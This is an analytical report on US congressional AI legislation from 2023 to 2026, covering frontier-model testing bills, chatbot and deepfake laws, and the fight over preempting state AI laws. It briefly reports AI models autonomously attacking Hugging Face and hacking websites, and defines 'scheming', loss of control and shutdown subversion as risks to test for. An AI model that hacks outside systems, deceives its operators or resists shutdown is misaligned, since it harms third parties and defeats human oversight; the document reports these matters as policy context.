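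On 12 September the subcommittee heard three witnesses on the outline. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reports that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the outline a "strong and positive" step and wanted "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure. William Dally of Nvidia said companies should not release models before they were safe, but he called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction" and argued that no country controlled a chokepoint in the technology. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, worried that audits and assessments were "half measures" and thought Congress should also ask whether some systems should exist at all.

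### Why the framework did not become a bill in 2023

Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but none appeared. The two senators do not seem to have publicly explained why, though four obstacles are visible.

The Hawley-Blumenthal outline left open the decisions most likely to divide people: where the oversight body would sit, how powerful a model had to be to need a license, and what would happen if a model failed its tests. Any bill would have had to settle these questions, and IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia disagreed on them.

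Separately from the Judiciary hearings, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI for senators, executives and researchers, the first of them the day after the September hearing. He and three colleagues finished a report in May 2024 that left legislation to the committees and did not endorse a licensing body.

Jurisdiction was also a problem, because neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sat on the Commerce Committee, where Ted Cruz, the ranking member, opposed licensing. The senators had already drafted one part of the outline as a bill that would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230. In December 2023, Hawley asked for unanimous consent to pass it, but Cruz objected.

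President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed part of the senators' agenda by requiring companies training the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The order probably made a law seem less urgent to Democrats, though it gave no one a right to sue and the next president could revoke it, as Trump did in January 2025.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

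Hawley introduced a narrower bill, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. Hawley was now in the majority party, and the president was moving away from safety rules, as FedScoop noted in *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. The full text is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

The bill would cover anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Only the largest training runs had reached it by then. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass a resolution before it took effect.

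Developers would have to take part in a testing program and hand over what the secretary asked for. This could include the system's code, training data, design details and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it).

The Department of Energy would run the program and have 90 days to set it up. It would test the systems in classified conditions, with teams trying to break their safeguards as skilled attackers would. It would bring in independent evaluators where feasible and give each developer a report on the risks. The department would be well suited to this work because its laboratories already handle nuclear secrets and run some of the world's fastest computers.

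A developer that refused could not release the system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill counts publishing a model's weights as a release, so developers of open models would face the same condition.

The bill is stricter than the 2023 outline because it would let the government demand a model's weights, but weaker because its ban applies only to companies that don't cooperate. If a company handed everything over, the department could not stop it from releasing a model that did badly in the tests. The department would gain that power only if Congress acted on its plan for permanent oversight, which would be due within 360 days and updated every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

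In that plan, the department would have to propose options for what to do if "artificial superintelligence" seemed likely, including "potential nationalization". Hawley, a Missouri Republican, thus sponsored a bill that raised the possibility of the government taking over AI development, though only as an option for Congress to study.

The tests would look for "adverse AI incidents", such as loss of control, use of AI as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators. The definition also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Loss of control covers any system that breaks its operators' rules, so a customer service chatbot that offers a forbidden discount would technically qualify, and testers would have to decide which cases mattered.

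One reasonable objection to the design is that a government store of every leading model's weights would be a tempting target for foreign spies, although testers who see only what a company chooses to show them may miss dangerous abilities. Another is that classified tests would hide the results from the public, although they would protect details about weapons. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat with a House bill of her own, similarly said that safety work should be done openly in the Commerce Department, not buried in the national security apparatus.

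The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz by then chaired. The American Institute of Physics tracker page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) listed no action after the introduction and no cosponsor except Blumenthal. The bill had reached the third step on the scale of support with a coalition of two senators, the smallest possible.

### The push for a vote in September 2026

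The bill got new attention after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an OpenAI test in July 2026. In a letter to Altman, Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and asked 16 questions, as LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). He wrote on behalf of the HSGAC subcommittee he chairs, which planned an investigation. AI companies disclosed other cases in which their models had hacked government websites and outside firms.

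Then, in early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out about existential risks from their companies' products. Senators had heard such warnings in 2023 mostly from executives and professors, but these came from people who worked on the systems, just after incidents that members of Congress could point to.

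Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. They argued that the hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations "are not enough."

Republican leaders were not persuaded. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. The bill did not propose a moratorium. Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. In the Senate, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no AI proposal ready for a vote before the midterm elections.

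Hawley answered the president's case indirectly, saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". This description fits the bill, but the bill would also end the administration's freedom to stop testing whenever it liked.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a safety bill that competed with S. 2938. Its supporters told reporters it was the only realistic chance before the election. Those talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A survey of bills by Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed Hawley's bill among three with no timetable for a vote.

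On 29 September, Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed a set of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". The next day Hawley held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents in his HSGAC subcommittee. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described the reactions. Blumenthal, who also sits on HSGAC, urged colleagues to back S. 2938. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and the subcommittee's ranking member, said voluntary commitments would not be enough. Among the Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody asked about incident reporting and harm to children.

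Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, recommended that outside evaluators work inside the companies during development, not only before release. His recommendation points to a gap in S. 2938, whose ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a system. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. Under the bill, the Energy Department could have demanded information about those models, but the ban would not have stopped the test.

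Hawley also introduced a bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call reported that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the subcommittee that hacking laws may be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He preferred strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were careful.

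### Leach's study of the hearings

The "Oversight of AI" hearings could be read as senators absorbing the industry's view of its own product, as Leach argues in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Her study covers all six hearings, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, grouped passages that expressed a common way of thinking about AI into themes, and noted which ideas the senators shared with the industry.

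Leach found three such ideas:

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman said OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer one day, but that its current systems couldn't do so. Two months later Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat.
- **AI is inevitable.** Dally and Booker both said the genie was out of the bottle, and Blumenthal did not believe a pause would happen.
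- **American companies serve American values.** Witnesses warned against copying Chinese or European regulation, and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

In her view, these ideas made strict regulation look futile or unpatriotic and distracted from present harms, such as discrimination and AI's energy use.

The quotations show that senators and executives used similar language, but not that the executives caused the similarity. Leach has no record of what the senators thought beforehand, and Democrats such as Coons could easily have wanted to compete with China without Nvidia's influence. She presents selected examples and does not count how often each idea came up or how often a senator challenged it. She also does not report that a second person checked the coding, a common safeguard in this kind of research.

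Her figures for industry influence are also inconsistent. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her own table lists 21 witnesses. It includes ten from industry only if Marcus and Bengio count, and both came to warn about the industry. Three more had left technology companies, including William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer. He told the last hearing, in September 2024, that weak security would once have let hundreds of employees steal the company's best models.

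Leach writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation to limit the companies' power, but she does not discuss the 2023 Hawley-Blumenthal framework. Its licensing proposal is the strongest evidence against her conclusion. The framework would have exposed every AI company to private lawsuits and required a license to develop frontier models, which conflicted with IBM's call to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology.

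Altman himself asked for licenses in 2023, and a defender of the study could fairly suspect that they might suit OpenAI by keeping out smaller rivals. But following the industry's lead poorly explains what Hawley and Blumenthal did in 2025. In May of that year Altman opposed requiring approval before release, yet four months later the senators introduced a bill that would make OpenAI hand over its weights on request or stop releasing new models.

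Leach's argument seems to hold better for the limits of the debate than for the content of the bills. The senators fought the companies over the rules of the AI race but accepted the race itself. Nobody on the subcommittee seriously pursued a pause, and S. 2938 would let companies keep training larger models while the government studied them.

### What joins Hawley and Blumenthal

Everything Hawley and Blumenthal have written together reflects both a distrust of large technology companies, mainly because of social media, and a fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. A senator can hold either view without the other, and the two favor different laws. A senator who thinks extinction is science fiction might still want to sue OpenAI, while an admirer of the company might want the government to test its models for help with bioweapons.

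| | Distrust of large companies | Fear of catastrophe | What the senators proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the law acts | After harm, through lawsuits | Before release, through tests | Both in 2023, tests in 2025 |
| Who must comply | Dominant companies | Anyone with a dangerous model | Developers above a capability or computing threshold, and high-risk uses in 2023 |
| Publishing weights | Welcome, because it spreads power | Risky, because nobody can recall them | Treated like any other release in 2025 |
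| Who decides | Judges and juries | Government experts | Regulators and courts in 2023, the Energy Department in 2025 |

The two grounds conflict most over licensing. Someone afraid of a catastrophe wants a regulator to approve AI systems in advance, because a lawsuit after a pandemic would come too late. But a license costs a small company relatively more than a large one, and large companies are good at influencing regulators. Hawley had raised the problem of influence in May 2023. The September framework partly addresses it with strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff, meant to prevent "capture". Private lawsuits are another partial answer, since people could still go to court if the regulator became lax.

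Openly published models caused a similar conflict, because their spread could weaken the power of a few companies but also make misuse easier. In June 2023, after Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, the two senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how the company had assessed the risks. They were more worried about misuse, and two years later they proposed putting open models under the same rule as other models.

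The senators resolved such conflicts mostly by including both concerns. The definition of an adverse incident in S. 2938 covers both a system that subverts its own shutdown and the erosion of economic competition and healthy labor markets. This let them support the same text without agreeing on which danger was worse. Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" in 2023 was unemployment, while Hawley began with elections and manipulation, so neither started with the risk of extinction.

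Distrust of the companies probably came first and made the warnings easier to act on. Hawley's plainest statement of the case in September 2026 was about product safety. He called AI agents "a product" and said that if a reckless design crashes a hospital emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. The argument applies to data breaches and to far worse harms, and it does not require a position on superintelligence.

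It has attracted few Republicans, however. Most who spoke at his hearing put competition with China first, and Thom Tillis, who rejected Trump's word "hoax", still wanted the industry to write the first rules. Many in both parties distrust technology companies, but Republicans more often object to the censorship of conservatives than to unsafe products.

Unless the Senate acts first, S. 2938 will lapse in January 2027. If the sponsors reintroduce it, they may gain support from Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's ranking member, who has called for independent testing of AI. They would still need more Republicans, as Hawley is the bill's only Republican sponsor so far.

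## Bills to protect children and victims of deepfakes

In October 2025, a month after introducing their bill to test frontier models, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act, which would keep children away from chatbots that act as friends or lovers. It did much better than the testing bill. By December it had twelve sponsors, and in April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0.

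Child protection was barely on the agenda in 2018. Hurd and Kelly's white paper mentioned fake videos only as one of several tools for malicious actors. Since ChatGPT's release, the most prominent AI-related law has been the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent. Its author, Ted Cruz, has called it the only major AI bill to become law in this Congress, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). His description leaves out the AI provisions in the defense bill, but the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) also listed the act as the only enacted AI bill in mid-2026.

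### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of her into nudes and shared them on Snapchat. Such deepfakes had once taken some skill to make. Cruz said the images of Berry stayed up for months, until his office intervened. In June 2024 Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a bill that covered both fake and real images.

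The Senate Commerce Committee approved Cruz's bill by voice vote in July 2024. Maria Cantwell, who clashed with Cruz over other bills at the same markup, told Communications Daily that this one was a "good bill". The Senate passed it that December. Negotiators then added it to a year-end spending package, but it was dropped when Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package as a whole.

Cruz became chair of the committee in January 2025 and skipped a second markup. On 13 February the Senate took the bill from the committee and passed it by unanimous consent, according to a Tech Policy Press tracker. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. The House passed it on 28 April by 409 to 2, a wider margin than for the AI Training Act in 2022. The two votes against came from Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison. President Trump signed it on 19 May.

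### The crime and the duty to remove

The law has two main parts. The criminal part took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for the other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

The text, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. If the image is a "digital forgery", a reasonable person must be unable to tell it from a real one, so a crude cartoon does not count. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors also have to show that:

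- the publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm;
- the victim had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern.

When the victim is under 18, the Take It Down Act requires prosecutors to show an intent to humiliate, harass or abuse the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish is also a crime. Making an image and keeping it private is not a crime under this law, though other laws cover sexual images of children.

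The second part applies to websites and apps that mainly host what their users post. They must give people a way to report an intimate image, remove it within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. The FTC enforces this part, and platforms can face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

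### The dispute over removal requests

Critics mainly objected to the removal system, which they expected people to use against lawful speech. A platform that deletes a post in good faith is safe from lawsuits even if the post turns out to be legal, but it risks a penalty if it leaves the post up. With 48 hours to decide, a cautious company will delete when in doubt. The removal part also lacks the exception for matters of public concern. Unlike the similar system in copyright law, it has no appeal for the person whose post is removed and no penalty for false requests.

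The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would turn to automated filters. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make publishing such images a crime, also thought the removal system was open to abuse. The advocacy site ModernAction's summary, *Understanding S.146* (2026), describes the risks that people will use false requests to silence critics and that the FTC will lack the resources to enforce the law. Massie called the bill "ripe for abuse". Trump gave the critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online."

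Cruz and Klobuchar replied that they had drafted the crime narrowly, and pointed to the reasonable-person test and the protection for good-faith disclosures, such as those to the police. Those are decent answers on the criminal part, but they do not help much with removals, where the safeguards are a signature and a good-faith statement that someone willing to lie can supply.

Enforcement of the platform duty began on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or have no process for them. It had already sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, among others, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance* reported that the FTC then warned 12 "nudify" sites, whose tools turn a photograph of a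 clothed person into a sexual image. The act does not forbid selling such tools, so the FTC based its warning on the sites' lack of a removal process, and said in its letter that it had not formally found a violation. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group that had lobbied for the law, reported the first seizures of website domains.

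The FTC is using the law, mostly against targets that nobody defends. This enforcement doesn't show whether wrongful removals are common. Platforms don't have to publish how many requests they receive or how many are false, so abuse could be common or rare without anyone outside the companies knowing.

### The parents' hearing and the GUARD Act

On 16 September 2025 Hawley chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on chatbots. Matthew Raine testified that ChatGPT had coached his 16-year-old son towards suicide. Megan Garcia blamed her 14-year-old son's death on a chatbot from Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. Both parents had sued, and OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused the death of Raine's son. On the day of the hearing OpenAI announced plans to estimate users' ages and treat teenagers differently.

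Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act six weeks later. The next day Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The bill would:

- ban companies from offering AI companions, meaning chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional closeness, to anyone under 18;
- make every chatbot tell users that it is not human and not a licensed professional;
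- make it a crime for a company to knowingly or recklessly offer minors a chatbot that engages in sexually explicit conduct or encourages suicide, self-harm or violence, with fines of up to $100,000 per offense.

Companies would have to verify the age of all users, including adults, to identify minors, K-12 Dive reported. By December 2025, the Republican sponsors were Josh Hawley, Katie Britt, Tom Cotton, James Lankford and Mike Lee, according to Sen. Hawley's office (*Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, 2025). Seven Democrats were also sponsors.

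The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched from the room (Sen. Josh Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)). Hawley complained of a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*). Civil liberties and privacy groups also objected to language they considered overly broad (The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors*). A Republican and a Democrat introduced a House version on the day of the vote. In early December the Senate bill was apparently still waiting for a floor vote.

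### Family accounts, and the quarrel with the House

Cruz took a different approach in April 2026 with the CHATBOT Act, which he sponsored with Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat behind the AI in Government Act. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, joined them. (A House bill with the same short name is about chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.)

The bill would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a "family account", which would let parents control and monitor their use and have the strictest safety settings on by default. Teenagers would need a parent's consent. The bill would also limit manipulative features, ban targeted advertising to minors and fund research on how chatbots affect children. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* reports that committee staff wanted a law that courts would not strike down on free speech grounds,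 as they have struck down many state laws on children's online safety.

Hawley's bill would bar a 16-year-old from using companion chatbots, while Cruz's would let a parent allow it. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for an approach closer to Cruz's. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which usually favors light regulation. She thinks age verification and blanket bans have already failed for social media and would cut children off from useful tools, so she prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. The strongest objection is that parental controls only work if parents know their child is using the chatbot, and the parents at the hearing said they had not understood what was happening.

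On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that included family accounts (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The package also contained the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill by Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn that would require social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors.

That duty of care is the obstacle, because the House had passed its own package without it on 29 June, by 267 to 117 (Stanciuc 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The House version would make chatbots tell minors that they are not people or licensed professionals, but would not require family accounts. Blumenthal had already called the House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). Republicans never held more than 220 House seats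 in this Congress, so at least 47 Democrats voted for the package. Both chambers therefore had bipartisan coalitions, but they supported different bills.

| Bill | Lead senators | Main requirement | Furthest vote | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Crime of publishing intimate images, removal within 48 hours | House, 409–2 | Law |
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No AI companions for minors, age checks for everyone | Senate Judiciary, 22–0 | Apparently awaiting a Senate vote |
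| CHATBOT Act | Cruz (R), Schatz (D) | Family accounts under 13, parental consent for teenagers | Senate Commerce, unanimous, as part of a package | Apparently stuck between the chambers |
| DEFIANCE Act | Durbin (D), Graham (R) | Lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Senate, unanimous consent | No House vote |

### Why members agreed

Members could see who had been hurt. A senator who opposed the GUARD Act in committee would have done so in front of bereaved parents. By contrast, nobody can yet name a victim of an AI catastrophe, and people harmed by statistical disparities in lending may not know it.

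The duties are also easier to accept, because removing one kind of image after a complaint is a small burden on a platform and does not slow research. Cruz, who dismissed catastrophic risk as theoretical and opposed licensing, could write such a bill. The bills also did not raise the argument over equity that split the commerce committees, because deciding whether an image is sexual and unwanted does not require comparing outcomes between racial groups.

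Hawley and Blumenthal introduced two AI bills a month apart in 2025. The bill on testing frontier models went to Cruz's committee, and the GUARD Act went to Judiciary, where both sponsors sit. The difference in committees explains some of the difference in how the bills fared, but the subject seems to have mattered too. The GUARD Act gained ten more sponsors before any committee had voted on it, while the other bill gained none.

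ChatGPT influenced the chatbot bills more than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The chatbot bills would have no purpose without chatbots that people want to talk to. The TAKE IT DOWN Act borrows its definition of an intimate image from a March 2022 law that let people sue over real intimate images shared without their consent, so Congress was already protecting these victims before ChatGPT's release. AI greatly increased the number of victims and gave Congress a reason to return to the subject.

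### Two bills that stalled

The DEFIANCE Act has the same advantages that helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but as of 2 December the House had not voted on it. The bill would let people sue anyone who knowingly made, shared or solicited a sexually explicit deepfake of them, with damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the case involved assault, stalking or harassment (Semblen, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, 2026). The Senate passed it without objection in July 2024 and again in January 2026. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, has lobbied for it at the Capitol twice this year (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). OpenAI supports it, as does Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that usually worries about censorship (*Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*).

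The bill's lead sponsor in the House is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, with Florida Republican Laurel Lee. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) repeated another outlet's report that Republican leaders were holding the bill back so that Ocasio-Cortez could not claim a success before a possible presidential run in 2028. DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026) reported that she said much the same. The evidence is thin because it comes from unnamed sources and from Ocasio-Cortez, who has the most to gain from the claim.

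Private lawsuits are a second possible reason, because House Republicans objected to them in the 2024 privacy bill. In June 2024, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, similarly objected that platforms trying to remove deepfakes could face a flood of suits. But any one senator could have stopped the deepfake bill a month later and again in 2026, and none did. Its suits also mainly target the people who make and spread the images, rather than companies in general. I find the sponsor explanation more plausible, though both could easily have contributed.

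The NO FAKES Act failed for a clearer reason. It would give everyone a property right in their voice and likeness, which reaches far beyond sexual images. The bill would protect real victims, but the material it covers is much harder to separate from protected speech than the material covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act. When Blackburn asked for unanimous consent on 30 September 2026, Cruz objected that satire and the AI videos Trump posts might become illegal, although he had voted for the bill in committee that summer. Chris Coons, its Democratic sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

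Identifiable victims and narrow duties therefore seem to remove the arguments against a bill, but they don't guarantee it a vote. Cruz had the first lady's support, and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had strong reasons to pass a bill she backed. Ocasio-Cortez needs Johnson to schedule her bill before the House adjourns in December. Democrats will control the House floor from January, but the sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill and get it through the Senate a third time.

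## The House task force and the fight over state AI laws

Ted Cruz's bills on deepfakes and family accounts went through committee without recorded opposition, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove his largest AI project, a ban on state AI laws, from a budget bill. Cruz voted to remove it.

Disagreement over preempting state laws had already helped stop the privacy bills of 2022 and 2024. In those years, party leaders in both chambers sought agreement on AI outside the committees, but they left preemption unresolved.

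### The Senate's closed forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings would not be enough for technology moving so fast. He organized the nine AI Insight Forums with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and one fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Most sessions had a single theme, such as jobs, elections, copyright, national security or catastrophic risk. Senators mostly listened while executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates talked.

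The first forum, on 13 September 2023, brought Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates together with more than 60 senators. Schumer told reporters afterwards that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, though this was about the least that such a group could agree on. The forum was closed to the press and the public, and Josh Hawley refused to attend because he objected to the largest companies advising the Senate in private.

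The four senators published their roadmap on 15 May 2024, which Michigan Public's *A bipartisan group of senators unveils a plan to tackle artificial intelligence* (2024) called long-awaited. Their most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research, a figure from the National Security Commission on AI, though press coverage, including Jalonick (2024), *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, described it as a three-year total. On most other subjects, they asked committees to consider legislation without saying what it should contain. Civil rights and consumer groups responded with a "shadow report" complaining that the senators had been specific about funding but vague about protecting the public.

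### The House task force

Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, set up the House task force on AI in February 2024. Its 24 members were split equally between the two parties, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). The majority party in the House normally gives itself more seats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, chaired the task force, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had studied computer science, was co-chair. The task force had no power to report a bill.

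The task force delivered its report to Johnson and Jeffries on 17 December 2024 (Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). The report has 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, by its own count as quoted in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). Some summaries, such as the law firm Steptoe's, give 85 recommendations.

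The task force's report has chapters on subjects from national security and copyright to farming and health care. The members generally advised checking whether AI had created a new problem before writing a new rule, letting existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, and proceeding in small steps. Hurd and Kelly had said much the same in 2018. The task force also wanted agencies to tell people when AI played a part in government functions, an idea from Comer and Raskin's bill. It saw little evidence so far for restricting openly published models.

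One chapter of the task force's report dealt with preemption. The members wrote that Congress could override state laws in several ways, such as by setting a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. They called the legal and policy questions complex and recommended that Congress study the existing rules in each sector. They did not say whether Congress should override any state AI law, or whether a federal standard should be a floor or a ceiling, which became the central dispute of the next two years.

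NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* reported at the time that quick action was unlikely and that Obernolte did not know what would happen to the task force. Johnson and Jeffries did not renew the task force. A year later, Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2025) announced a House Democratic Commission on AI, which had no Republicans. Lieu was one of its three co-chairs, and Democrats who had served on the task force had key roles.

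The task force's most lasting effect may have been on its members. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, sponsored a frontier AI bill in 2026, and the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs wrote another. The two bills differ on the question the report left open.

### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the ban on state AI laws in May 2025. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The ban included no federal rules to replace the laws it would have blocked.

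The committee put the ban into its part of the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's package of tax and spending cuts, and approved that part 30 to 24 on party lines. A budget bill of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Republicans needed no Democratic votes. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 to 214, again without Democrats. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted yes, said in June that she hadn't known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. The vote therefore showed little about how many House Republicans wanted the ban.

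Senate rules exclude provisions from a budget bill if their effect on the budget is only incidental, which was a problem for the ban on state AI regulation. Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, got around this by rewriting the ban so that states that regulated AI would lose access to federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) explain in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

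Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was among those who objected. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Over the last weekend in June, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that would have lasted five years and exempted laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. But critics said a state might have been unable to enforce an exempted law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Nearly any rule burdens an AI system somehow, so a company could have argued against each of the exempted laws.

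Blackburn backed out on Monday 30 June, saying there were "problems with the language". That night she and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, introduced an amendment to delete the whole provision. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) lists Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, as the third sponsor. The Senate adopted the amendment after four in the morning on 1 July. Thom Tillis, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote to keep the ban.

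The vote count exaggerates how much senators disliked the ban. Cruz told colleagues that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Cruz had an obvious interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the ban, also said that hours earlier it had looked as though it might survive. Once the deal collapsed, its supporters had nothing to gain by defending it in a recorded vote. A handful of Republicans probably made the difference between passing the ban and defeating it.

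### Who opposed the ban

The opponents agreed on very little except that the provision should go.

- **Parents and children's groups** wanted to keep the only rules they had. Megan Garcia, who blames a chatbot for her son's death, wrote to lawmakers that the ban would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".
- **Artists and the music industry** wanted to protect laws like Tennessee's. Blackburn made their case on the Senate floor, along with that of children and broadcasters, and said it was states that had acted while Congress had not.
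- **Republican governors** defended the right of states to make their own laws. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led a letter from a majority of them. Republican legislators and attorneys general objected too.
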